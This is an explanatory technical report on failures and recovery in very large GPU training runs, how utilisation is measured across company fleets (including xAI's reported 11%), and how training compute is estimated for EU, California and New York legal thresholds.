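In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU stops the whole job, so larger jobs stop more often. Meta has published failure records for training on about 16,000 and 32,000 GPUs, where interruptions took up at most a tenth of the time. Its engineers estimate that on 100,000 GPUs, interruptions would take up more than half the time unless most of the cluster can keep training while the rest recovers.

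### Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 stops in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, or 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. Wan and colleagues quote 2.78 hours as Meta's interval between hardware failures, but that figure is the 54 days divided by all 466 stops, including planned maintenance and software bugs.

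Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It attributes 58.7% to GPU problems, but its published counts for these add up to 268 of the 419 stops, or 64%. The discrepancy comes from the largest category, faulty GPUs, which is listed as 30.1% of the total although its 148 cases make up 35%.

Despite these failures, effective training time was above 90%. The average stop therefore took less than 17 minutes from training, even if stops caused all the lost time. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

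### A later run on about 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for Meta's recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With around 4,000 servers, the job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours. Effective training time was 95% to 97%, so the job lost an average of about five to eight minutes per interruption.

The table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions in the two runs, with percentages calculated from the published counts. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, and its watchdog stops a job when an exchange takes too long.

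| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Operating system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 (11.4%) |
| NCCL watchdog timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
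| Server maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Silent data corruption (the later job's count includes other numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Other | 62 (14.8%) | 20 (2.9%) |

GPU memory became the leading cause mainly because other GPU faults declined. Memory failures fell from 0.65 to 0.53 a day per 1,000 servers, while faulty GPUs fell from 1.3 to 0.17. Salpekar and colleagues credit the decline to earlier work on specific faults and a policy of quickly removing GPUs that malfunction. Some new problems appeared, including a firmware bug that left solid-state drives unable to write.

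Fast recovery also depends on finding the faulty server quickly. When a job hangs, Meta's diagnostic tool works out which data exchange is blocking the others, then which GPU in that exchange failed to join or stopped making progress. Engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and the tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases.

### Why recovery takes longer on 100,000 GPUs

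For a job on 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The recovery time has four main parts:

- Allocation, which means finding replacement GPUs. This can take five minutes if the job returns all its GPUs and requests a new set, but much less if the operator keeps a few spares ready.
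- Network start-up, in which NCCL sets up the connections between GPUs. This took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, so it took 12 times as long with six times as many GPUs. Meta was already using its own version of NCCL, designed to start faster.
- Loading, which includes starting the training software, reading the checkpoint and checking the hardware. This hardly grows with the size of the cluster.
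- The first step, in which the job also compiles code and fills its queue of training data. This took about 200 seconds with spares ready, compared with 20 seconds for a normal step.

Large tests are so expensive that Meta could not repeat these measurements, and some of the times vary a lot between attempts.

The 44% also seems to exclude the work a job repeats after returning to its last checkpoint. If each checkpoint paused training for 10 seconds, the formula in the previous section would give a best interval between checkpoints of about two and a half minutes. Checkpoint pauses and repeated work would reduce effective time to roughly 35%.

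### Testing the 18-minute estimate

The 18-minute estimate is hard to reconcile with Meta's more recent failure data. If failures grow in proportion to the number of servers, the published rates give these results for 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers:

| Source of the failure rate | Failures a day per 1,000 servers | Time between failures | Effective time with 10-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
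| Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes | 80% |
| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 30 minutes | 67% |
| Meta's older A100 cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes | 44% |

Only the A100 rate, which Kokolis and colleagues measured, matches the 18-minute figure. Salpekar and colleagues call that figure an estimate from their studies in one passage and production data in another, and they do not explain how they arrived at it. They may have scaled up the A100 rate, or a new cluster spread over several buildings may fail more often than the 32,000-GPU job suggests.

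The share of time left for training depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, stopping everything for 10 minutes after each failure would leave 80%, as much as Meta expects from its new method at the higher rate.

### Training without the failed replica

Meta's method is called fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism (FT-HSDP). It divides the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart:

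1. In a normal step, the replicas exchange gradients as in ordinary data parallelism.
2. If a GPU fails, the others notice when an exchange has made no progress for 60 seconds.
3. Each remaining replica checks whether all its GPUs finished exchanging gradients. If they did, it updates its parameters. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
4. The remaining replicas continue with a smaller total batch while the failed one gets a new server and restarts.
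5. When the restarted replica is ready, it copies the current model from a healthy replica while the others train the next step.
6. At the end of that step, the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero. This adds nothing to the sum, but the replica receives the same total as the others and applies the same update, so all the copies match again.

The last two steps avoid the usual problem that a returning replica is out of date by the time it finishes copying. They add no delay as long as the copying takes less time than a training step.

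NCCL could not add or remove replicas without restarting everywhere, so Meta wrote its own program for exchanging gradients between replicas. The servers' CPUs track which replicas are taking part, and the GPUs move the data. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, the program was about as fast as NCCL.

Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost to each failure. But each replica has to store the whole model, so smaller replicas need more memory per GPU. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

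### What Meta measured and what it calculated

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The GPUs formed 12 replicas of 8,192 and trained a model with several trillion parameters. Throughput stayed at about 450 teraFLOP/s per GPU before one replica failed in the test, while the other 11 were running, and after the twelfth returned. Without failures, the method was as fast as ordinary training.

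After the engineers shut down one replica, the others took about three minutes to detect the failure, adjust and repeat the interrupted step. When the replica returned, it delayed the others by about another 100 seconds.

These two delays add up to nearly five minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues give the total as about three. Their figure is realistic if two fixes work as intended. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. Meta had since fixed the bug and found a solution for the power system, but had not repeated the test.

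The 80% effective time is a calculation based on the 18-minute estimate. In each 18-minute cycle, the full cluster trains for 8 minutes, everything stops for 3, and 11 of the 12 replicas train for the remaining 7:

effective time = (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80%. With the delays measured in the test, the result would be about 72%. With a failure every 50 minutes and a three-minute stall, it would be 93%, compared with 80% for ordinary recovery. The method helps in every case, but the gain is 13 percentage points at the lower failure rate and 36 at the higher one.

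### Effects on model quality

Losing a replica makes the batch smaller, which could affect how well the model learns. The full-scale test was too short to measure this, so Salpekar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 H100s, using 500 billion tokens. In the harshest case, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

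The training error fluctuated more during failures but returned to the level of uninterrupted training. Results on four test datasets did not clearly differ from those of uninterrupted training. Scaling down the updates to match the square root of the share of healthy replicas smoothed out the fluctuations.

This is reasonable evidence that a varying batch size does little harm to small models. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold for models with trillions of parameters, and almost no company could afford to train such a model several times to check.

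### ByteDance's ByteRobust

ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, still stops the whole job after a failure but tries to make each stop short. According to Wan and colleagues, it removes suspicious machines quickly and leaves the exact diagnosis for later. It tries simple remedies first:

1. Monitoring software checks the machines every few seconds and removes any with a clear fault. This resolved 32.5% of failures in 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs.
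2. If the cause is unclear, ByteRobust stops the job and tests the GPUs and network. If everything passes, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts on the same machines, which resolved 22.7%.
3. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code, which resolved 9.2%.
4. As a last resort, it repeats part of the training on different groups of machines to find the faulty one. Only 1.2% of failures required this.

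When a job hangs without an error message, ByteRobust compares what the program is doing on each machine, looks for outliers, and removes the whole group they belong to. In a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but it avoids leaving thousands of other GPUs idle during a diagnosis.

ByteDance replaces removed machines with spares that already have the software installed. It keeps enough spares for 99% of expected cases, which means four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. For code changes, ByteRobust restarts the program without requesting new machines. On 16,384 GPUs, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for putting the job back in the queue.

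These methods helped the 9,600-GPU job reach its ETTR of up to 97%. If a job on 100,000 GPUs had as many incidents per server and lost as much time to each, it would lose about 30% of its time. This estimate is rough because a larger cluster takes longer to restart but does not need more code changes.

### Proposals for even larger clusters

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for clusters on which restarts take longer than the time between failures. It builds on replication, in which several groups of GPUs process the same data so that the result survives if one group fails. Ordinary replication with 20 copies takes 20 times as much computation.

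SPARe also assigns each portion of the batch to several groups, but each group has its portions in a different order. At first, each group processes only the first portion on its list, and together the groups cover the whole batch. When a group fails, the others reorder their lists to cover its portion with as little extra work as possible. The job restarts only when all the groups assigned a particular portion have failed. With 600 groups and 20 copies of each portion, the job could survive 426 failures on average while doing 2.8 times the normal computation.

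Unlike FT-HSDP, SPARe always processes the full batch, so the updates to the model do not change. But its extra computation is worthwhile only if failures would otherwise waste more than about half the time.

Lee and colleagues tested the method only in simulations of a cluster with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and restarts that take an hour. With it, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for ordinary replication. Training with checkpoints alone made almost no progress. The simulations did not include FT-HSDP, and the failure rate is an extrapolation from Llama 3.

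Another approach is to restart faster on the same hardware. Many failures crash the training program but leave the GPUs usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the model's current state in memory outside the training program and has a second program ready to take over. This avoids both loading a checkpoint and repeating completed steps. On clusters of 6 and 72 A100s, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint systems tested. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs in which the hardware survived every failure, over 95% of the time was productive. If a machine needs repair or replacement, Leto falls back on ordinary checkpoints.

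*PHOENIX* (2026) describes a system that replaces a failed server with a spare without restarting the whole job. In tests on up to 512 A100s, training resumed after about 40 seconds. These tests used far fewer GPUs than the clusters where network start-up takes minutes.

### Comparing recovery methods

Researchers usually test each recovery method on the kind of training it was designed for. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, compared eight methods across seven ways of organising training, using eight V100 GPUs. No method was best everywhere. For ordinary data parallelism with a small model:

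| Method | Slowdown without failures | Time to restore the model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints on disk | 0.5% | about 0.16 seconds | repeats work since the last checkpoint |
| Copies in another machine's memory | 3.8% | about 0.02 seconds | repeats work since the last copy |
| Saving just before a failure | none | about 0.9 seconds | needs a warning about 1 second ahead |

Copying to memory slowed some pipeline-parallel and tensor-parallel jobs much more, by up to 176%, because the GPUs had more data to save and the training steps were shorter.

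The restore times make little difference if reconnecting the GPUs takes 2 to 10 seconds, as Aljbab and Barrak assume. Meta's 200 seconds for network start-up suggests that restore times matter even less on large clusters. Detecting a failure can take even longer. In six of the eight configurations tested without any recovery method, the remaining GPUs waited about 600 seconds before reporting an error, because that was the software's default timeout. Setting the timeout to 30 seconds in one of these configurations reduced the wait to 30 seconds.

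The benchmark provides little direct evidence about recovery. Of 142 combinations of method, training type and failure pattern, the researchers observed training continue or recover in only 10. They calculated the restore or reconfiguration time for 123, and the remaining nine could not work. In separate checks, actual restore times were 20% to 120% longer than calculated. The tests also excluded slow GPUs and silent data corruption.

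### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. The job keeps running, so neither ETTR nor MFU falls. But a wrong gradient from one GPU enters the sum that every copy of the model uses, so the error can spread through the whole model in a single step.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training. Both figures exclude any undetected corruption.

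Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults that silently corrupt data could produce invalid numbers, brief jumps in the training error or lasting changes to the parameters. The parameter changes can be hard to see. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the training error stayed close to normal while the parameters drifted from their correct values.

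Discovering a fault late can waste days of training. Suppose a run has an ETTR of 95% after 60 days, which means 57 days of productive training. Engineers then find that a GPU has been corrupting the model for the last three days and return to an earlier checkpoint. The run now needs about three extra days to reach the same point, and its ETTR falls to about 90%. If nobody finds the fault, the published ETTR remains 95% and the model may be worse.

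Finding the faulty machine can take much longer than an ordinary recovery. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors came from seven servers, and investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had stored them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

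Standard hardware tests miss many such faults. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected 70% of them. Both companies therefore also run training calculations that should give identical results every time and look for machines whose results differ.

If this fails, ByteRobust repeats part of the training on groups of machines. Suppose 24 machines form a grid of six rows and four columns. ByteRobust tests each row separately, then regroups the machines and tests again. The faulty machine is the one in a failing group both times. This method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usual, and that the fault reappears during the tests.

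Researchers have also tried to catch corruption during training. Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the updates for suspicious values and repeat the latest step when they find one, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors did lasting damage when they affected the part of attention that decides which tokens are relevant to each other. Their method recalculates that part and adds two safeguards elsewhere that need less computation.

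In tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, Xia and colleagues kept training close to normal despite deliberately introduced errors, but their protection increased running time by 1.7% to 6.8%. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time in total, so protection of this kind could take up about as much of a large run's time as all its visible failures.

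## Utilisation across a company's whole fleet

A company's average utilisation is usually well below that of its best training run. Engineers may spend months tuning a large run, but the same fleet also runs small experiments and serves users' requests. Some chips are kept in reserve, and others have no job assigned.

### Ai2's four metrics

Ai2 uses four metrics for its fleet, which it pictures as a pyramid. Availability, at the base, is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Occupancy is the fraction of available time assigned to a job. Impact is how often the most valuable jobs get the GPUs. Utilization, at the top, is the fraction of GPU capacity a job uses over its lifetime.

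Availability and occupancy can both be high while the chips do little arithmetic. A fleet with 95% availability and full occupancy delivers only 19% of its peak FLOP/s if its jobs average 20% of the peak of the chips they use. This figure doesn't measure the jobs' impact, because a GPU can do as many FLOP for a worthless job as for a valuable one.

GPUs can sit idle even when demand exceeds supply. Ai2's roughly 150 researchers request two to three times as many GPUs as it has. But when Ai2 reserved sets of GPUs for important projects, some sat idle when the team they were reserved for had nothing ready to run, even while another team was waiting. Ai2 now gives each project a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs.

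### Idle GPUs and long queues

Fixed quotas cause a similar problem. *DeepShare* (2026) followed a university cluster of 219 GPUs for a week. Twelve groups had monthly quotas, but researchers submitted most of their jobs in bursts during the day. A burst could use up a group's quota, so its next jobs waited while GPUs elsewhere were underused. GPU compute utilisation averaged 19.8%. On another university cluster, jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days while compute utilisation averaged 29%, according to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). Both percentages measure how busy the GPUs were, so MFU was probably lower.

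Large jobs can also be delayed because the idle GPUs are scattered across many servers, a problem called fragmentation. Suppose a cluster has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and 70 of the servers have one idle GPU while the rest have none. A job that needs eight empty servers, or 64 GPUs, cannot start even though 70 GPUs are idle.

*COMPASS-ABS* (2026) tested scheduling methods by replaying records of real jobs. Six existing methods left jobs waiting throughout one 90-minute period, almost always because of fragmentation. Most of these jobs needed more than 30 empty servers, but only 20 to 30 were empty. GPU utilisation stayed between 80% and 90%. A new method, which packs jobs more tightly and moves some while they are running, reduced the waiting to about ten minutes.

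A study of Alibaba's clusters, summarised in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), also found many idle GPUs in total. They were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs, were too far apart in the network, or were reserved by users.

Schedulers can fill gaps with small, low-priority jobs, which is called backfilling. They can also overcommit by assigning more work than the cluster could handle if every job used its full allocation. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes both as common practice.

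Operators also hold some capacity back from large jobs on purpose, as ByteDance and Reflection do with their spares.

### Small experiments

Developers rarely tune small experiments, because tuning can take longer than the experiment. Small jobs may also spend much of their time preparing data or evaluating models, which makes little use of a GPU.

*SAKURAONE* (2026) reports on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan that a team used to develop medical language models. Median GPU utilisation (the share of time the GPUs were busy) was 23.4% for jobs on one server, 17.7% for jobs on two, and 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32.

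These small jobs hardly affected the cluster's average. Jobs on up to four servers made up 86.4% of all jobs but only 4.6% of the GPU time. If they had averaged 20% utilisation and everything else 98%, the whole cluster would still have averaged about 94%. A fleet's average has to be weighted by GPU time, not by the number of jobs, so small experiments lower it substantially only if they take up a large share of that time.

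Large jobs can also be inefficient. Among the 608 NVIDIA jobs described earlier, the nine on 5,888 GPUs had an average reported MFU of 13.6%, compared with 35.0% for the 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers the average for all 608 from 25% to about 23%, although a true fleet average would also have to weight jobs by their running times.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

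Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. It usually has a low MFU because the model generates an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs 2 FLOP per token, so a chip that generates 64 answers at once does 64 FLOP for every byte it reads. An H100 could do about 290 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so its utilisation cannot exceed about 22%. Reading the stored data for attention lowers this limit further.

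Demand also varies over the day. In spring 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity when working hours in Europe and the Americas overlapped (Alderson 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). It counted usage during those hours more heavily towards subscribers' limits. A fleet large enough for the busiest hours has spare chips at other times unless the operator finds other work for them.

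Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model generates answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The training chips then update the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest arrangement, training cannot start until all the answers in a batch are ready. If a typical answer has 2,000 tokens but the longest has 20,000, the batch takes about ten times as long as a typical answer, and much of the hardware is nearly idle towards the end.

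A developer can generate the answers, or rollouts, on separate chips from those used for training. Anthropic runs both rollouts and customer inference on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Chen and Patel (2026) in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*. The training chips may still sit idle until the answers are ready, unless the model trains on answers that a slightly older version of it produced.

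Reinforcement learning also makes MFU harder to define. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If a company counts only the tokens it trains on, the chips that generate answers add to the denominator but not the numerator.

### NVIDIA's fleet averages

Pedersen and colleagues reviewed NVIDIA's clusters and found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% they consider healthy. The average excludes the many workloads that did not report MFU, and their MFU may have been higher or lower.

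Counter measurements avoid this gap. Over 54.8 million GPU-hours, general language-model training averaged 17.2% TFU (the newer name for OFU), while the best-tuned runs reached 30% to 40%. These figures come from the AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with its December 2026 post. According to the summary, inference and reinforcement learning with many rollouts should have lower TFU.

The typical training job at NVIDIA therefore does about half as much arithmetic per GPU as the best ones, even though the company designs the chips and much of the software. TFU includes recomputation, so the average MFU may be lower than 17.2%. Both averages cover only training jobs and leave out GPUs that had no job, so neither describes the whole fleet.

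### How laboratories divide their compute

Leading AI laboratories do not publish a full breakdown of how they use their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research and development spending went to experiments and unreleased models, and only a small part to the final training runs of released models.

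Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that inference accounts for roughly half of the AI industry's spending on compute. The two estimates cover different companies and possibly different years. Both are also shares of spending, which can differ from shares of chip-time because prices per chip vary.

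Both suggest that the MFU of a final training run describes only a small part of a large laboratory's computing. Suppose a company spends 10% of its chip-time on final runs at 40% MFU, 40% on experiments at 20%, and 50% on inference at 5%. Its average MFU is 14.5%, even if every chip always has a job.

### xAI's 11%

The most widely reported fleet figure comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. That spring, xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, told staff in a memo that its computing performance in training was "embarrassingly low" and that the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes the memo but gives no percentage.

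The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that its MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks. Its source had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the publication that most competitors struggled to exceed 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

It is not publicly known which jobs or exactly which weeks the 11% covers, or what denominator xAI used. The denominator could include all 500,000 GPUs or only those in training jobs, and it could use their peak throughput for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The table shows three invented fleets that would each average 11%.

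| Share of GPUs in training | MFU in training | Average for the other GPUs | Fleet average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | – | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 25% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

In the first fleet, training itself is very inefficient. In the last, training is about as efficient as it was for Llama 3, and the average is low because most GPUs are doing something other than training. Nicolls's comment was about training performance, which suggests that inefficient training was at least part of the problem.

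All of xAI's GPUs could have been running jobs at 11% MFU, because MFU measures arithmetic, not the number of chips in use. A training run with an MFU of 40%, for example, does not leave 60% of its GPUs switched off. Some articles nevertheless took the 11% figure to mean that most of xAI's GPUs were unused. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* converts it into the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs.

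The comparison with 40% can also mislead, because 40% is typical of a single well-tuned run. If xAI's figure is an average over all its training jobs, NVIDIA's 17.2% is a better comparison. xAI would still be well behind, but by about a third instead of almost three quarters.

### Possible causes

The Information's explanation is that researchers train in bursts, using many GPUs at once and then fewer while they study the results and decide what to do next. This could explain a low MFU only if xAI's average includes GPUs that were idle between jobs.

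The South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, cited by Tom's Hardware, gives another explanation: Colossus 1, xAI's first large site, mixed faster and slower chips. It combined about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives a similar mix of roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. In a synchronous job that uses all three types, the faster GB200s have to wait for the older chips.

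Mixed hardware alone is unlikely to have caused such a low figure. If a single job had divided its work equally among all 220,000 GPUs in Mirae's count, each GB200 would have been limited to the speed of an H100, which has the same peak throughput as an H200. At 16-bit precision, the job could have used about 88% of the site's combined peak, so an MFU of 40% would have fallen to about 35%. xAI could also have avoided this loss by keeping each job on one type of chip.

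Tom's Hardware applies the 11% figure to Colossus 1 alone, but that site had fewer than half of the roughly 500,000 GPUs in The Information's report. If the figure covers the whole fleet, the mix of chips at one site explains even less of it.

Wccftech blames the size of the fleet, because idle time adds up when hundreds of thousands of GPUs work together. Large jobs do lose efficiency this way, but the loss depends more on the number of GPUs in each job than on the number the company owns. In Meta's test on about 98,000 H100s, the GPUs reached about 45% of their 16-bit peak, so a large cluster can run well above 11%, at least up to that size.

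### What became of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to lease all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. Anthropic needed the site mainly for inference, which suits mixed hardware better than training does because different chips can serve different users without waiting for one another. According to Mirae, xAI had already moved its main training work to Colossus 2, a newer site that uses only NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

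xAI also rented capacity to Google, and the fleet kept growing. By September 2026 the company planned to add another 660,000 GPUs that year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports.

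Leasing out underused GPUs can make a fleet more valuable without raising its MFU. If Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, the site may do no more arithmetic per second than before, but that arithmetic would serve paying customers.

### Meeting a target with useless work

Employees can raise a utilisation figure without doing anything useful. Ai2 retells a story from a 2011 paper in which a search company gave teams their own machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. Some users responded by adding infinite loops to their programs.

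Something similar may have happened at xAI. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting on a personal website, mentions that some teams reran completed tests to improve their usage figures. This is second-hand and weak evidence, but the method would work with any of the usual measures:

| Target | Useless work that would meet it |
|---|---|
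| Occupancy | a job that holds GPUs and does nothing |
| GPU utilisation | an infinite loop on each GPU |
| TFU | multiplying random matrices |
| MFU | repeating a finished training run |

MFU is the hardest of these measures to inflate, because its formula includes only the arithmetic a model needs. But a repeat of an old experiment counts the same as a new one.

Pressure to avoid waste can make this worse. Musk has warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offence, according to Udinmwen. If managers judge waste by a utilisation figure, engineers have a strong reason to keep it high whether or not the work is useful.

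A low figure can also make useful work look wasteful. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled used 73.5% of GPU time. Most of that time was probably not wasted, because developers commonly set a high maximum number of training steps and end a run once the model stops improving.

Ai2 tried to change the incentives instead of setting a stricter target. Researchers had been holding GPUs with empty jobs and raising the priority of their work until every scheduled job was marked "high". Managers now divide GPU time among projects in advance, according to the impact they expect, so an empty job uses up time that its owner could have spent on research. The system still depends on managers' judgement of which research is valuable.

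## Estimating training compute for legal thresholds

The utilisation of a training run affects its cost and can also determine which laws apply to the model. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain number of FLOP to train. Developers rarely count these operations directly, so they estimate them.

### Two methods

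One method starts from the model and uses the 6ND formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation

For Llama 3.1 405B, the first method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about 6% less than a detailed count that includes attention, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission. The second method gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 16,384 H100s, 60 days, an MFU of 41% and an effective training time of 90%. The two results are close, considering that "around two months" is only a rough duration.

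If a developer has already chosen the model and the amount of data, low utilisation makes the run longer but leaves its training compute unchanged. Utilisation matters most to someone who knows the number of chips and the dates of the run but not the model, which is often the case for outsiders.

The two methods are also less independent than they seem. Developers calculate MFU from the model's FLOP count, so a hardware estimate based on reported MFU repeats any error in that count. For the NVIDIA job whose MFU fell from 54% to 18% after a correction, both methods would have given three times the true compute. Counters on the chips provide a more independent check.

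### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

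A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate text, images or video (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

The European Commission (2025) describes both estimation methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers can choose either method, but they should document their assumptions. In their best judgement, the true value should be within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. To stay under the threshold even with a 30% error, an estimate has to be below about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

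The table shows what the Commission includes in cumulative compute. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Need not count |
|---|---|
| all training that updates the model, including fine-tuning | evaluations and safety tests |
| generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
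| training other models whose parameters become part of this one | training a "parent" model from whose outputs this one learns |
| | exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | activation recomputation |

These definitions can affect the estimate more than any error in utilisation. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up their compute, as the Commission's rule seems to require, gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP.

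The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues suggest an adjustment for BitNet, a method that trains models with 1-bit numbers. They would replace the 6 in the formula with as little as 0.16 because BitNet's operations use much less energy. That would cut the estimate by a factor of up to 38, but the adjusted figure would reflect energy use rather than the number of operations.

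The Commission gives the 6ND formula only for some dense models, using the total number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues recommend using active parameters instead. For Reflection's Beam, this gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a third of the EU threshold. Using all 501 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the threshold.

A footnote in the guidelines restricts the formula to models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their context. Almost every language model meets this condition, since for a context of 8,192 tokens the parameter count need only be well above 683. The formula leaves out attention, and its accuracy depends on the width of the model's layers relative to the context length. In the 7.5-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, attention made up 22% of the FLOP at 8,192 tokens, so the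 error is 29% of the reported estimate, just inside the Commission's margin.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

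### California, New York and Congress

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

The law applies to a developer once it starts a training run intended to use that much compute. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

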